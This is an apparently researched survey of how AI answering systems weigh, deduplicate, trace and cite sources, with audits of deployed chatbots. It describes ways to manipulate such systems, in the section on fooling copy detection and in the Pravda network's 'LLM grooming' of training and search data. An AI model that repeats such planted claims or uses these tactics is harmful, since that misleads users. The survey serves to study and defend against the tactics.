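Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 book listings from 877 online bookshops, and checked the listed authors against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote was right for 71% of the books. Accounting for the shops' accuracy raised this to 79%, and accounting for copying instead raised it to 83%. Accounting for both raised it to 87%, or 89% when similar author lists also counted as support for one another. A vote among just the ten most copied shops was right only 58% of the time.

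The method can be fooled, however. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, 1,000 fake sources that only copied could not get one false answer accepted. When the fakes copied half their answers and filled in the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough when the fake source they copied was right about everything else and they copied 80% of its answers. Someone who wants to plant a single falsehood can therefore hide it among accurate material. Planting five falsehoods this way took more than 700 fakes, because the shared errors revealed the copying.

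### When an encyclopedia becomes its own proof

Circular sourcing happens when one source copies a claim from another and is then cited there as independent confirmation. In February 2009, shortly before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous editor added "Wilhelm" to his long list of first names on German Wikipedia. Several news organisations copied the list, including Spiegel Online and *Bild*, which printed it on its front page. When other Wikipedia editors questioned the name, someone cited the Spiegel Online article as proof.

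An anonymous editor invented the claim that appeared in the encyclopedia entry and the two news reports. An answering system that retrieved all three would have found three well-known publishers in agreement. Publisher ratings would have made the problem worse by giving each copy a high weight.

Wikipedia's edit history records the time of each change, so a system can check whether a claim appeared there before newspapers printed it. If a name enters an article on Sunday and the newspapers first print it on Monday, their reports shouldn't count as confirmation unless they give another origin, such as the minister's office. A system that stores only the current version of the article can't make this check.

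### The Pravda network

Some agreement between web pages is manufactured, as in the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Russian material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a French government agency that found more than 190 of these sites in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites produce no original content and collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A claim that appears on 150 of these sites may therefore have only one origin.

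The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The tactic is to publish a large number of articles so that they get into models' training data or the search results the models use. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Moscow-based network's false claims 33% of the time. The test covered 15 false stories, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database.

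A peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), found much less. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots in two countries and collected 416 responses. Only 5% supported a false claim. Thirty-four responses (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four of these used the links to support the claim, and most of the others described the claim as unverified or disputed.

The researchers blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. All the links appeared in responses to prompts about obscure claims. Fourteen of these responses were to NewsGuard's prompts, and 20 were to prompts the researchers had written to match particular Pravda stories. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some responses that had flagged the claims as disinformation. Their own audit was small and used only English prompts.

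*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested four chatbots in five languages for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. About 18% of 300 responses cited sources linked to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. Only two links came from the Pravda network.

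The newest test focused on data voids and found far more repetition. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index commissioned questions about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true.

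Most of the gap between 5% and 70% probably comes from which questions were asked and whether a repeated claim counts when the model adds a warning. The results are fairly consistent if these sites matter mainly on subjects nobody else has covered. None of the tests measured how often ordinary users ask such questions, and Maristany de las Casas concludes that the available data can't show whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

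Blocking the sites may not be enough. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1. But 10 of the 34 answers still agreed with the false claim, compared with 13 without the list, and the sample is too small to establish a difference. One possible reason is that other pages had already repeated the claims. ISD found hundreds of web pages that linked to Pravda articles, including some from news outlets and academic institutions, and more than 80% of those it reviewed treated the articles as credible. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia contributors citing the network too, so a system that blocks every Pravda site could still retrieve the network's claims from Wikipedia.

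Other campaigns place false material directly on credible-looking sites. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (July 2026) described a study by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported or amplified claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation, while 52% directly refuted them.

### Pages written by AI or written to win citations

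Language models have made it easy to publish many differently worded pages with the same claim. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often AI search engines cite AI-written pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and the answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted text from 19,154 of these pages and ran it through Pangram, a program trained to distinguish human from AI writing. Pangram classified 3,056 pages (16%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.

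Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before 2022 or on 200 texts that the researchers had generated with recent models. But it missed about 31% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-written material. If it missed the same share of AI-written pages among those cited and flagged no human writing as AI, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-written. However, finding no errors in 200 human texts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, and nobody had confirmed that all 105 articles were AI-written. The audit also can't show whether a model wrote a page from scratch or a person used AI to rework a draft.

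Publisher ratings would do little to help find these pages. The 25 most cited websites accounted for only 2.9% of them, and the rest came from a very large number of sites, many of which the search engines cited only once. Allaham and Diakopoulos also checked 200 of the flagged pages for a disclosure of AI use and found none.

An AI-written page can be accurate, and the audit didn't check whether these pages were. They are a problem for a system that counts agreement because they may not be independent. If ten publishers ask the same model which foods lower blood pressure, they may all publish the same mistake in different words, without seeing one another's pages. Checking for shared errors could catch this where checking for shared text would not.

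Some companies publish pages specifically so that AI systems will cite them. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands that use AI to write "best" lists in which they rank themselves first. A mattress company would put its own mattress at the top whether or not it was the best, so the ranking has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A hundred such pages should not change the system's belief about which mattress is best. The company's page may still be good evidence of the mattress's size and price.

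### Removing duplicates, counting origins and capping clusters

A system can reduce the effect of repetition by merging similar pages, counting original sources instead of pages, or limiting the weight of any one group of similar pages. All three methods can also discard real agreement, because independent witnesses often use similar words. Five phone owners could easily write "battery drains overnight since the update" without reading one another's posts.

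The next table shows the probability each method would give the claim in the five forum posts, starting from 20% and assuming the posts have similar wording in both cases.

| Method | Five copies (correct result: 33%) | Five independent posts (correct result: 89%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count every page | 89% | 89% |
| Merge similar pages | 33% | 33% |
| Limit the cluster's likelihood ratio to 4 | 50% | 50% |
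| Count origins, if they are known | 33% | 89% |

Merging similar pages takes little computation and works well on long articles, because two writers are very unlikely to produce the same paragraphs by chance. It is much riskier for short posts, reviews and complaint forms, which different people may word the same way. A developer can require a closer match for short texts, but then the system will miss more copies. A system that uses embeddings to find paraphrases might also merge a manufacturer's denial with the complaint it denies. It should compare the pages' claims before merging them, and keep any correction that appears in only one copy.

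Counting origins gives the best result in the table, but only because the system is assumed to know them. When pages don't credit their sources, the system has to guess the origins from wording, dates and shared errors, and guessing from wording brings back the problem of similar witnesses. Counting origins can also undervalue checking. A newspaper that reads the forum post and tests the update on ten phones adds its own evidence, but its report has the same origin as a site that pasted the post.

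Claude came close to counting origins in one of GDI's examples. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, it reported the Russian Defence Ministry's claim and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the ministry. When asked the same question eight times, Mistral gave four different kinds of answer, some of which presented the capture as fact.

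A cap is useful when the system can't tell copies from independent posts. It limits the damage from a network of 150 sites without counting a group of real witnesses as one source. But it is wrong in both columns of the table, and a manipulator can get around it by varying the pages enough to form several clusters. The limit of 4 is also arbitrary, so a developer would need to set it using examples with known origins.

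Small details can help the system decide when to lift the cap. Independent owners are likely to agree about the drain but mention different phone models, dates and measurements, whereas copies tend to repeat the same ones. If three of the five posts contain their own measurements and the other two repeat figures from them, the system should count three origins. With a likelihood ratio of 2 for each, the probability that the update drains the battery rises from 20% to 67%.

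## Recording where each claim came from and checking the citation

An answering system can count a claim's origins only if it can identify them, and recording them when it collects each document leaves far less to guesswork. This record, called the claim's provenance, covers where the claim came from, who made it, when, and what has happened to it since. A citation shows the reader part of that record. Even with an accurate record of where a passage came from, a system may cite it for a sentence that the passage doesn't support.

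### What a provenance record contains

The table shows a record for the sentence "Antibiotics do not shorten the common cold" in an invented guideline.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | National guideline on respiratory infections, section 3.2 | Finding the claim again, and telling whether two pages share an origin |
| Author | A health agency's expert panel | Looking up a reliability score |
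| Date | Published 12 January, downloaded 3 March | Comparing the claim with newer ones |
| Version | Fourth edition, with a fingerprint of the file | Noticing later changes |
| Source type | Clinical guideline | Choosing a tier |
| Transformations | Converted from PDF, split, summarised by a model | Finding the step that caused an error |
| Status | Current; established finding | Removing withdrawn claims and keeping hedges |

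The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from the file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The status field records the document's standing, such as current or retracted, and the claim's epistemic status.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for such records. W3C's *PROV-DM* describes provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which can help others judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a sentence. An activity, such as a download, uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an entity or activity. W3C published the twelve PROV documents in April 2013, according to Dublin Core, a metadata organisation.

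The next table follows the guideline into an answer.

| Entity | Activity that produced it | Agent | Earlier entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline, fourth edition | Writing and review | Health agency | The trials it cites |
| Stored copy | Download | The service's crawler | Guideline, fourth edition |
| Passage 17 | Splitting | Splitting program | Stored copy |
| Research note | Summarising | Language model | Passage 17 |
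| Sentence in the answer | Writing | Language model | Research note |

Readers can trace the answer back to the guideline and its trials by following the table from the bottom up. If the agency withdraws the guideline, the service can work down from the top to find everything it has to check again.

PROV defines the format of a record but doesn't ensure its accuracy, so a service should rely where possible on what it observed itself, such as the address it downloaded the file from.

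### Where pipelines lose the record

Standard RAG works without any of this information. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that the basic design has no way to track authorship, control versions, detect changes to a document after it enters the index, or show which versions informed an answer. Developers who want these functions have to build them separately.

A system often first loses track of where a claim came from when it splits a document into passages. *ReqGenX* (2026), a system that processes old software requirements, avoids this by storing the document's identifier, file name and section title with each passage. It also gives every output an identifier that links to the source document and the individual requirement.

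Keeping the record is harder in deep research systems, in which several components search, take notes and write a long report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the point at which three open-source systems lose their citations. A judging model compared sentences that each component had written with the material that component had received. It sorted the mistakes into four kinds:

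- The material doesn't support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The material had citations, but the sentence has none.
- The sentence has some of the citations it needs but not all.

In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of extracts from single documents were wrong, while 70.8% of sentences in the research notes, which combined several documents, contained a mistake. But 84.7% of the citation errors in the final reports originated in the component that assembled the report. In another system, MS-Agent, the final report sometimes cited the system's own notes by number instead of citing source documents, which left readers with no source to check.

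These percentages are approximate. When people labelled 50 of the AI-Q sentences themselves, the judging model chose the same label for 76% of them.

### Attaching a citation to a sentence

Many systems add citations while they write. Each passage in the prompt has an identifier, and the model is instructed to put the matching identifier after each sentence. An example prompt in *CITECHOICE* (2026) requires a citation on every factual sentence and allows only the sources provided. A program can then replace each identifier with a link, so the model doesn't have to write web addresses, which it might get wrong.

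Other systems write the answer first and then look for a passage to support each sentence. This can find good evidence for a claim that came from the model's training, but the citation then shows where the reader can check the claim, not where the claim came from. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that, of the two approaches, the one that covers more claims gets fewer of its citations right.

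A working link proves very little about a citation. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's intended use. A forum post may exist and fully support the sentence "One person recovered after taking antibiotics", but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to take antibiotics.

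### Testing whether the source supports the sentence

The usual test of citation support is entailment: if the passage is true, the sentence must be true. For example, the passage "In six trials, antibiotics did not shorten colds in adults" entails "Antibiotics did not shorten adults' colds in these trials" but not "Antibiotics do not shorten colds in children". Both sentences would have high similarity scores with the passage. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) adds that logical support has a direction, which cosine similarity lacks. A passage can entail a sentence that doesn't entail the passage.

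Testers often split the answer into single claims, because one sentence can contain a supported claim and an unsupported one. People or a judging model then compare each claim with the cited passage. Two measures summarise the results:

citation recall = claims that their citations support / claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Suppose an answer about colds contains eight claims that need a citation. Six are cited, and the cited pages support four of those, so citation recall is 4/8, or 50%. If one supported claim has two links that both support it and the other five cited claims have one link each, five of the seven links support their claims, so citation precision is 5/7, or 71%.

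Tests differ in what they count as "support". The precision prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accepts a citation if the source backs some key points of the statement. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a preliminary check that passes any citation to an existing document on the right subject, and it tests for overclaiming separately. A score of 80% on one test may therefore reflect worse citations than 60% on another.

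### Audits of citation support

SourceCheckup was an early large audit of medical answers, which its developers describe in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). They asked five models 1,200 questions drawn from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. GPT-4 then judged more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. It agreed with a consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

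About 30% of the statements from the best system, GPT-4 with web search, had no support from any source in the same response. Nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement. For questions based on Reddit, its sources fully supported only 30% of answers. One response recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for an older type of defibrillator, but the source discussed only a newer type, which uses less energy.

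Newer models have largely stopped citing broken links, but they still cite pages that don't support their claims. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write research reports, then checked whether each link worked and whether the page was on topic and supported the facts. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
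| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column may be somewhat too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers' program applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences in that passage, including some it may not have been meant to cover.

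When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Another possible explanation is that reports based on only two calls contain fewer and simpler claims.

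In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use through 171,264 conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also ran 1,000 of the users' prompts through the companies' APIs. They used models to compare the claims in responses with the pages the systems had found, and these models agreed with people on 93% of sampled cases. The citation right after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the system and setting. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages the system retrieved but never cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page.

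Claims supported only by uncited pages should be the easiest to fix, because the system already has the evidence. A program could compare each claim with all the retrieved passages and add the missing citation. Claims without any support are a more serious problem. ChatGPT's unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

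*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved questions in biomedical research. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second judging model put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%, so the choice of judge can change the result.

Hirsch and colleagues measured a citation recall of 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model. They then tried two changes to AI-Q on a larger set of questions. Replacing the research notes with extracts from the cited pages raised recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the model not to use information without a citation raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so chance could explain the gains in recall, but both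 changes are simple enough to be worth trying.

### Accurate answers with poor citations

An AI answering system can become more accurate while its citations get worse. In an analysis for *The New York Times*, the AI startup Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the accuracy of AI Overviews rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, while the share of correct answers that readers couldn't verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable fell from about 54% to 40%.

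Google replied that the study had "serious holes". Oumi used its own program to judge whether an answer's links supported it. The test was also strict, since an answer failed unless its links completely supported it, according to the Miami Herald.

Frequent citation isn't a sign of accuracy either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots for 14 days in February 2026. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC News reports in six languages and asked the chatbots to cite their sources.

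| Chatbot | Responses with at least one link | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.31, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.54). With only six chatbots, it would need to be about 0.89 to be significant, so there could still be a relationship. But citation rate is a poor guide for choosing between these products. GPT-5 linked to a source in nearly every response and got about one question in seven wrong, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and was right more often than GPT-5.

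### Tracing a claim to its primary source

A claim's primary source is the document that first presents it along with the evidence, such as a trial report, a court judgment or a phone owner's own post. Answers often cite a later document that repeats the claim instead. Suzgun and colleagues took every question from a BBC article, but GPT-5 cited the BBC only 0.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The BBC restricts automated access to its site, so these low rates may reflect compliance with its rules more than poor searching.

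A secondary source can give the right answer, but it can also change the fact. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. Models that used English-language pages answered 10–12%, which matched those pages but was wrong for the question because the pages covered a different scope and time.

Citing a summary also hides how much evidence there is. Suppose an answer links to a health site's report that a zinc lozenge shortens colds by two days, and the site relied on a press release about one trial. The reader can't tell how many people took part in the trial or what dose they took. If the journal later retracts the trial's paper, the health site's page may not change.

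To find the primary source, a system can follow the link or reference behind the claim and check whether the cited document supports it. It repeats this until it reaches one with its own data or first-hand observation. It should compare the numbers at each step, since they can be wrong even in a press release from the researchers' own institution. If a paywall blocks the original, the answer can say "according to a news report on the trial" instead of citing a paper the system hasn't read.

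Occasionally, a cited source does not exist. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a check of 97.1 million references, of which 4,046, or about one in 24,000, were probably fake. Although low, the rate rose twelvefold from 2023 to 2025. Fake references can also be concentrated in a single paper. According to Khalpey, King and Abraham's *Retraction* (2026), a journal found that 25 of the 35 studies in their systematic review did not match any identifiable publication. A system that ranked sources by study type would have put that review near the top.

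### Retractions, corrections and new editions

A provenance record can be correct when the system collects a document and out of date a month later. A language model's memory won't reliably supply the missing update. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. The models identified only 12% to 18% as retracted, and the reasons they gave were usually wrong. When given the full texts of papers that were still valid, they wrongly labelled a paper as retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers.

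AI tools with web access can also fail to flag retracted papers. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. Each tool had five tasks per paper: give an overview of its topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, say whether the journal had retracted it, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five correctly for eight papers. The research tools SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus did not do so for any paper. In 8 of the 15 cases, SciSpace included the retracted paper in its topic overview or article list without a warning.

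A tool can also avoid citing a retracted paper by failing to find it. *AI misuse of retracted literature* used 93 questions based on retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek based only one. But ChatGPT was best at identifying the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek's low count may be due more to weak searching than to screening out retracted papers.

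A more dependable method is to look up each paper's status. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that a publisher registers with an organisation such as Crossref. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking papers against Crossref or the retraction notices in PubMed, a medical database, and the Retraction Watch database lists retractions too. A system could use these sources as follows:

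1. Store the DOI with every passage from an article.
2. Compare the stored DOIs with new notices every night.
3. Change the status of any affected article and add a link to the notice.
4. Use the provenance record to find every note and saved answer that relied on the article.
5. Rewrite those answers or add a warning.

This won't catch a news story about a retracted study unless the system has traced the story back to the study's DOI.

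Retracted papers are worth keeping, because people may ask what a paper claimed or why the journal withdrew it. A retraction also doesn't always overturn the finding. One of the 15 papers in the test was a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted it in 2018 because of problems with how the researchers had assigned people to diets, and published a new analysis with similar conclusions at the same time. A record that stored only "retracted" would leave out the replacement.

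If a journal corrects one dosage table, the system should replace the passages from that table and keep the rest. When a new edition of a guideline appears, the system should record an end date for the old one, so that it stops using the old edition for current advice but can still answer "What did the guideline recommend in 2019?" Many websites change their text without notice. The system can detect this by comparing fingerprints, but it should calculate the fingerprints from the main text only, or every new advertisement will look like a revision.

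### What signed content credentials prove

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for attaching a signed record to a photo, video or other file. A camera or editing program writes statements about the file, such as when it created it and what edits it made, adds a fingerprint of the content, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check that the holder of that key signed the record and that nobody has altered the file or the record since. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry after each change.

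Suppose a newspaper publishes a signed photo of empty supermarket shelves under the headline "Panic buying". The photo's credential may show that the newspaper's camera took it on Tuesday and that an editor cropped it on Wednesday. It can't show whether shoppers had emptied the shelves or staff had cleared them for cleaning. A propaganda site can also sign its articles, and the signature would prove only that they came from that site.

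A missing credential is weak evidence about a file, because most files never had one and some platforms remove it during upload. A system can use a valid credential to fill in the origin and transformations in its own record, but it still has to look up the signer's reliability separately.

*Beyond the Document* (2026) points out that credentials also don't determine what the answering model receives. The signature covers the whole file, so a reader can't use it to check a 100-word passage that the service has cut out and stored separately. The service has to verify the signature when it collects the file and keep the result with each passage.

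### Tracing what a model learned in training

Claims that a model produces from its training come with no record of their source. One way to look for the source is to search the training data for the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from the Allen Institute for AI that does this across trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The system finds long stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training data, retrieves the documents that contain them and ranks those documents with BM25.

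Exact matching works poorly once the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name broke a long match into short ones that many documents shared. Paraphrased prose would probably cause the same problem.

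Even an exact match doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from that document, since many others may contain it too. The search also requires access to the complete training data, which most leading AI companies don't publish.

Source-aware training tries to teach a model which document each fact came from. In 2024 Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues added an identifier to each training document, then trained the model to give the right identifier along with its answer. They demonstrated the method with a small model and invented biographies, where each fact had a clear source, but a fact on the web may have thousands. The model also produces the identifier from memory, so it can name the wrong document, just as it can get a fact wrong. A developer who uses a finished model through another company's service can't retrain it this way.

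For most systems, the practical option is to treat a claim that comes from the model's training as uncited and search for a document that supports it. If the search finds one, the system can cite that document, but the provenance record should note that the citation came after the claim. If the search finds nothing, the system can leave the claim out or tell the reader that it has no source.

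## What deployed AI products cite, and how that changed in 2026

The companies behind ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and similar products don't publish how they weight sources, so outsiders can only count the websites these products cite and look up how reliable those sites are. Audits in 2025 found that AI products seldom cited sites with very poor reliability ratings. In 2026, companies that track citations found that the sites ChatGPT cites can change sharply within days, usually without an explanation from OpenAI.

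### News outlets in AI search

The data for *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* came from a website where people ask two AI search models the same question and pick the better answer. Between March and May 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. The answers contained 366,087 citations to 83,533 websites. News outlets made up 2.1% of those websites and received 9% of the citations.

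Models from the same company cited much more similar outlets than models from different companies did. On a scale where 1 means identical citing patterns, pairs of models from the same company scored 0.82 to 0.99, and pairs from different companies scored 0.11 to 0.58. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Perplexity's cited the BBC, and Google's cited the Indian site indiatimes.com.

All the models concentrated their news citations on a small number of outlets and rarely cited low-quality ones. They also cited left-leaning outlets more than right-leaning ones. The audit measured leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans shared an outlet's links on Twitter, so this finding describes the outlets' audiences more directly than their reporting.

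Users didn't seem to care which outlets an answer cited. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets was significantly associated with the choice. A company that set its source weights from such votes would learn little about which outlets are reliable.

### Disputed claims in four chat assistants

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, took 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles on subjects where misinformation is common, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They wrote six prompts for each claim, three as a user who wanted to check it and three as a user who already believed it. They entered the prompts on the assistants' public websites because a company may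 filter sources differently for software developers.

They then rated the cited sites, mainly using Media Bias/Fact Check's scores. The table leaves out unrated sites. Sites with middling ratings, including social media, count as neither credible nor non-credible.

| Assistant | Sources per conversation | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Conversations that cited disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
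| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

When an assistant cites many sources, even a small share of bad ones adds up. Only 2% of GPT-5's rated sources were non-credible, but it cited a disinformation site in about one conversation in seven. GPT-4o did worst on the war in Ukraine, where 4.6% of its sources were non-credible. Vykopal and colleagues counted about 130 citations of disinformation sources on the war across the four assistants, and linked roughly three quarters of them to Russian propaganda outlets.

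In GPT-5's "thinking" mode, which spends longer on a question, 85.8% of sources were credible, compared with 69.8% without it. That gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and Perplexity, so auditors need to record the mode as well as the product's name.

The results may overstate performance on claims that nobody has checked. Every claim in the test came from a fact-checker, and ChatGPT cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations, but a new rumour has no fact-check to cite.

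### YouTube in Google's health answers

In January 2026, SE Ranking, which sells search marketing tools, published a study of where Google's AI Overviews get their health information. The company ran 50,807 German-language health queries from Berlin in December 2025 and counted 465,823 citations. The Overviews cited YouTube most often (Deda, 2026, *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*).

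| Website | What it is | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Video platform | 20,621 | 4.43% |
| NDR | Public broadcaster | 14,158 | 3.04% |
| MSD Manuals | Medical reference work | 9,711 | 2.08% |
| NetDoktor | Health portal reviewed by doctors | 7,519 | 1.61% |
| Praktischer Arzt | Job site for doctors, with health articles | 7,145 | 1.53% |

AI Overviews cited YouTube more than any single medical site, but less than medical sites as a group. SE Ranking put 34.45% of the citations, almost eight times YouTube's share, in a "more reliable" category that included hospitals, health insurers, medical charities, journals and government bodies. YouTube can lead the list because its thousands of channels share one web address, while each hospital has its own.

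The study's other main finding is that 65.55% of citations went to "less reliable" sources. This category included everything else, so a hospital's YouTube video would apparently count as less reliable than the same hospital's web page. Of the 25 most-cited videos, 24 came from hospitals, clinics or other medical channels. But those 25 videos make up under 1% of the YouTube links, and doctors' videos often make poorly supported claims. SE Ranking didn't check whether the answers or the videos were accurate.

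YouTube was only the 11th most linked site in Google's ordinary results for the same queries, with 5,464 links. SE Ranking left out the separate video boxes that Google often displays, so this comparison understates how often YouTube appears in an ordinary search. The low shares for academic and government sources are harder to attribute to the study's method. Academic research and journals received 0.48% of the citations, German government institutions 0.39% and other governments' institutions 0.35%.

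SE Ranking's study followed up an investigation by *The Guardian*, in which health experts reviewed individual AI Overviews. One told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, advice that specialists called wrong and potentially harmful. Google replied that the newspaper had taken many of its examples out of context, and that the great majority of AI Overviews were accurate and linked to trustworthy sites. Google's reply came before SE Ranking's study, so it doesn't address the study's figures.

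ChatGPT seems to use different sources for health. *YMYL Authority* (2026), by BrightEdge, another search marketing company, reports that ChatGPT's five most-cited health sites in late August 2026 all belonged to US government bodies or hospitals. The National Institutes of Health website appeared in answers to 43% of the tracked health prompts. YouTube still ranked first in Google's AI Overviews.

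### Reddit in ChatGPT's answers

Nearly all the data on changes during 2026 come from companies that help websites get cited by AI products. These companies have large samples, but they benefit if their customers believe that citations are unpredictable and need constant tracking.

The first changes were in the number of sources ChatGPT cited. Promptwatch's *ChatGPT Citation Drop After GPT-5.3* records fewer sources per answer from around 4 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3. seoClarity measured drops in citations on 8 March and 19 April, and a rebound in May.

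The sites ChatGPT cited also changed in late May. SISTRIX, a search software company, collected 100,000 German-language ChatGPT answers a day. On a normal day in May, the distribution of citations among websites shifted by 1% to 2%. On 22 and 23 May it shifted by 47%, just as ChatGPT began identifying itself as GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5 mini. Reddit, a site of discussion forums, gained most. Links to it rose by 59%, from about 1.2 to 1.9 per answer, while links to Wikipedia fell by 14% and links to YouTube by 18%.

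The sites on SISTRIX's lists of winners and losers account for a change of only about two of the roughly 30 links in an average answer. If the 47% figure is right, most of the shift must have happened among smaller sites. SISTRIX also notes that it can't separate the effect of the new model from that of any change OpenAI made to its search system at the same time.

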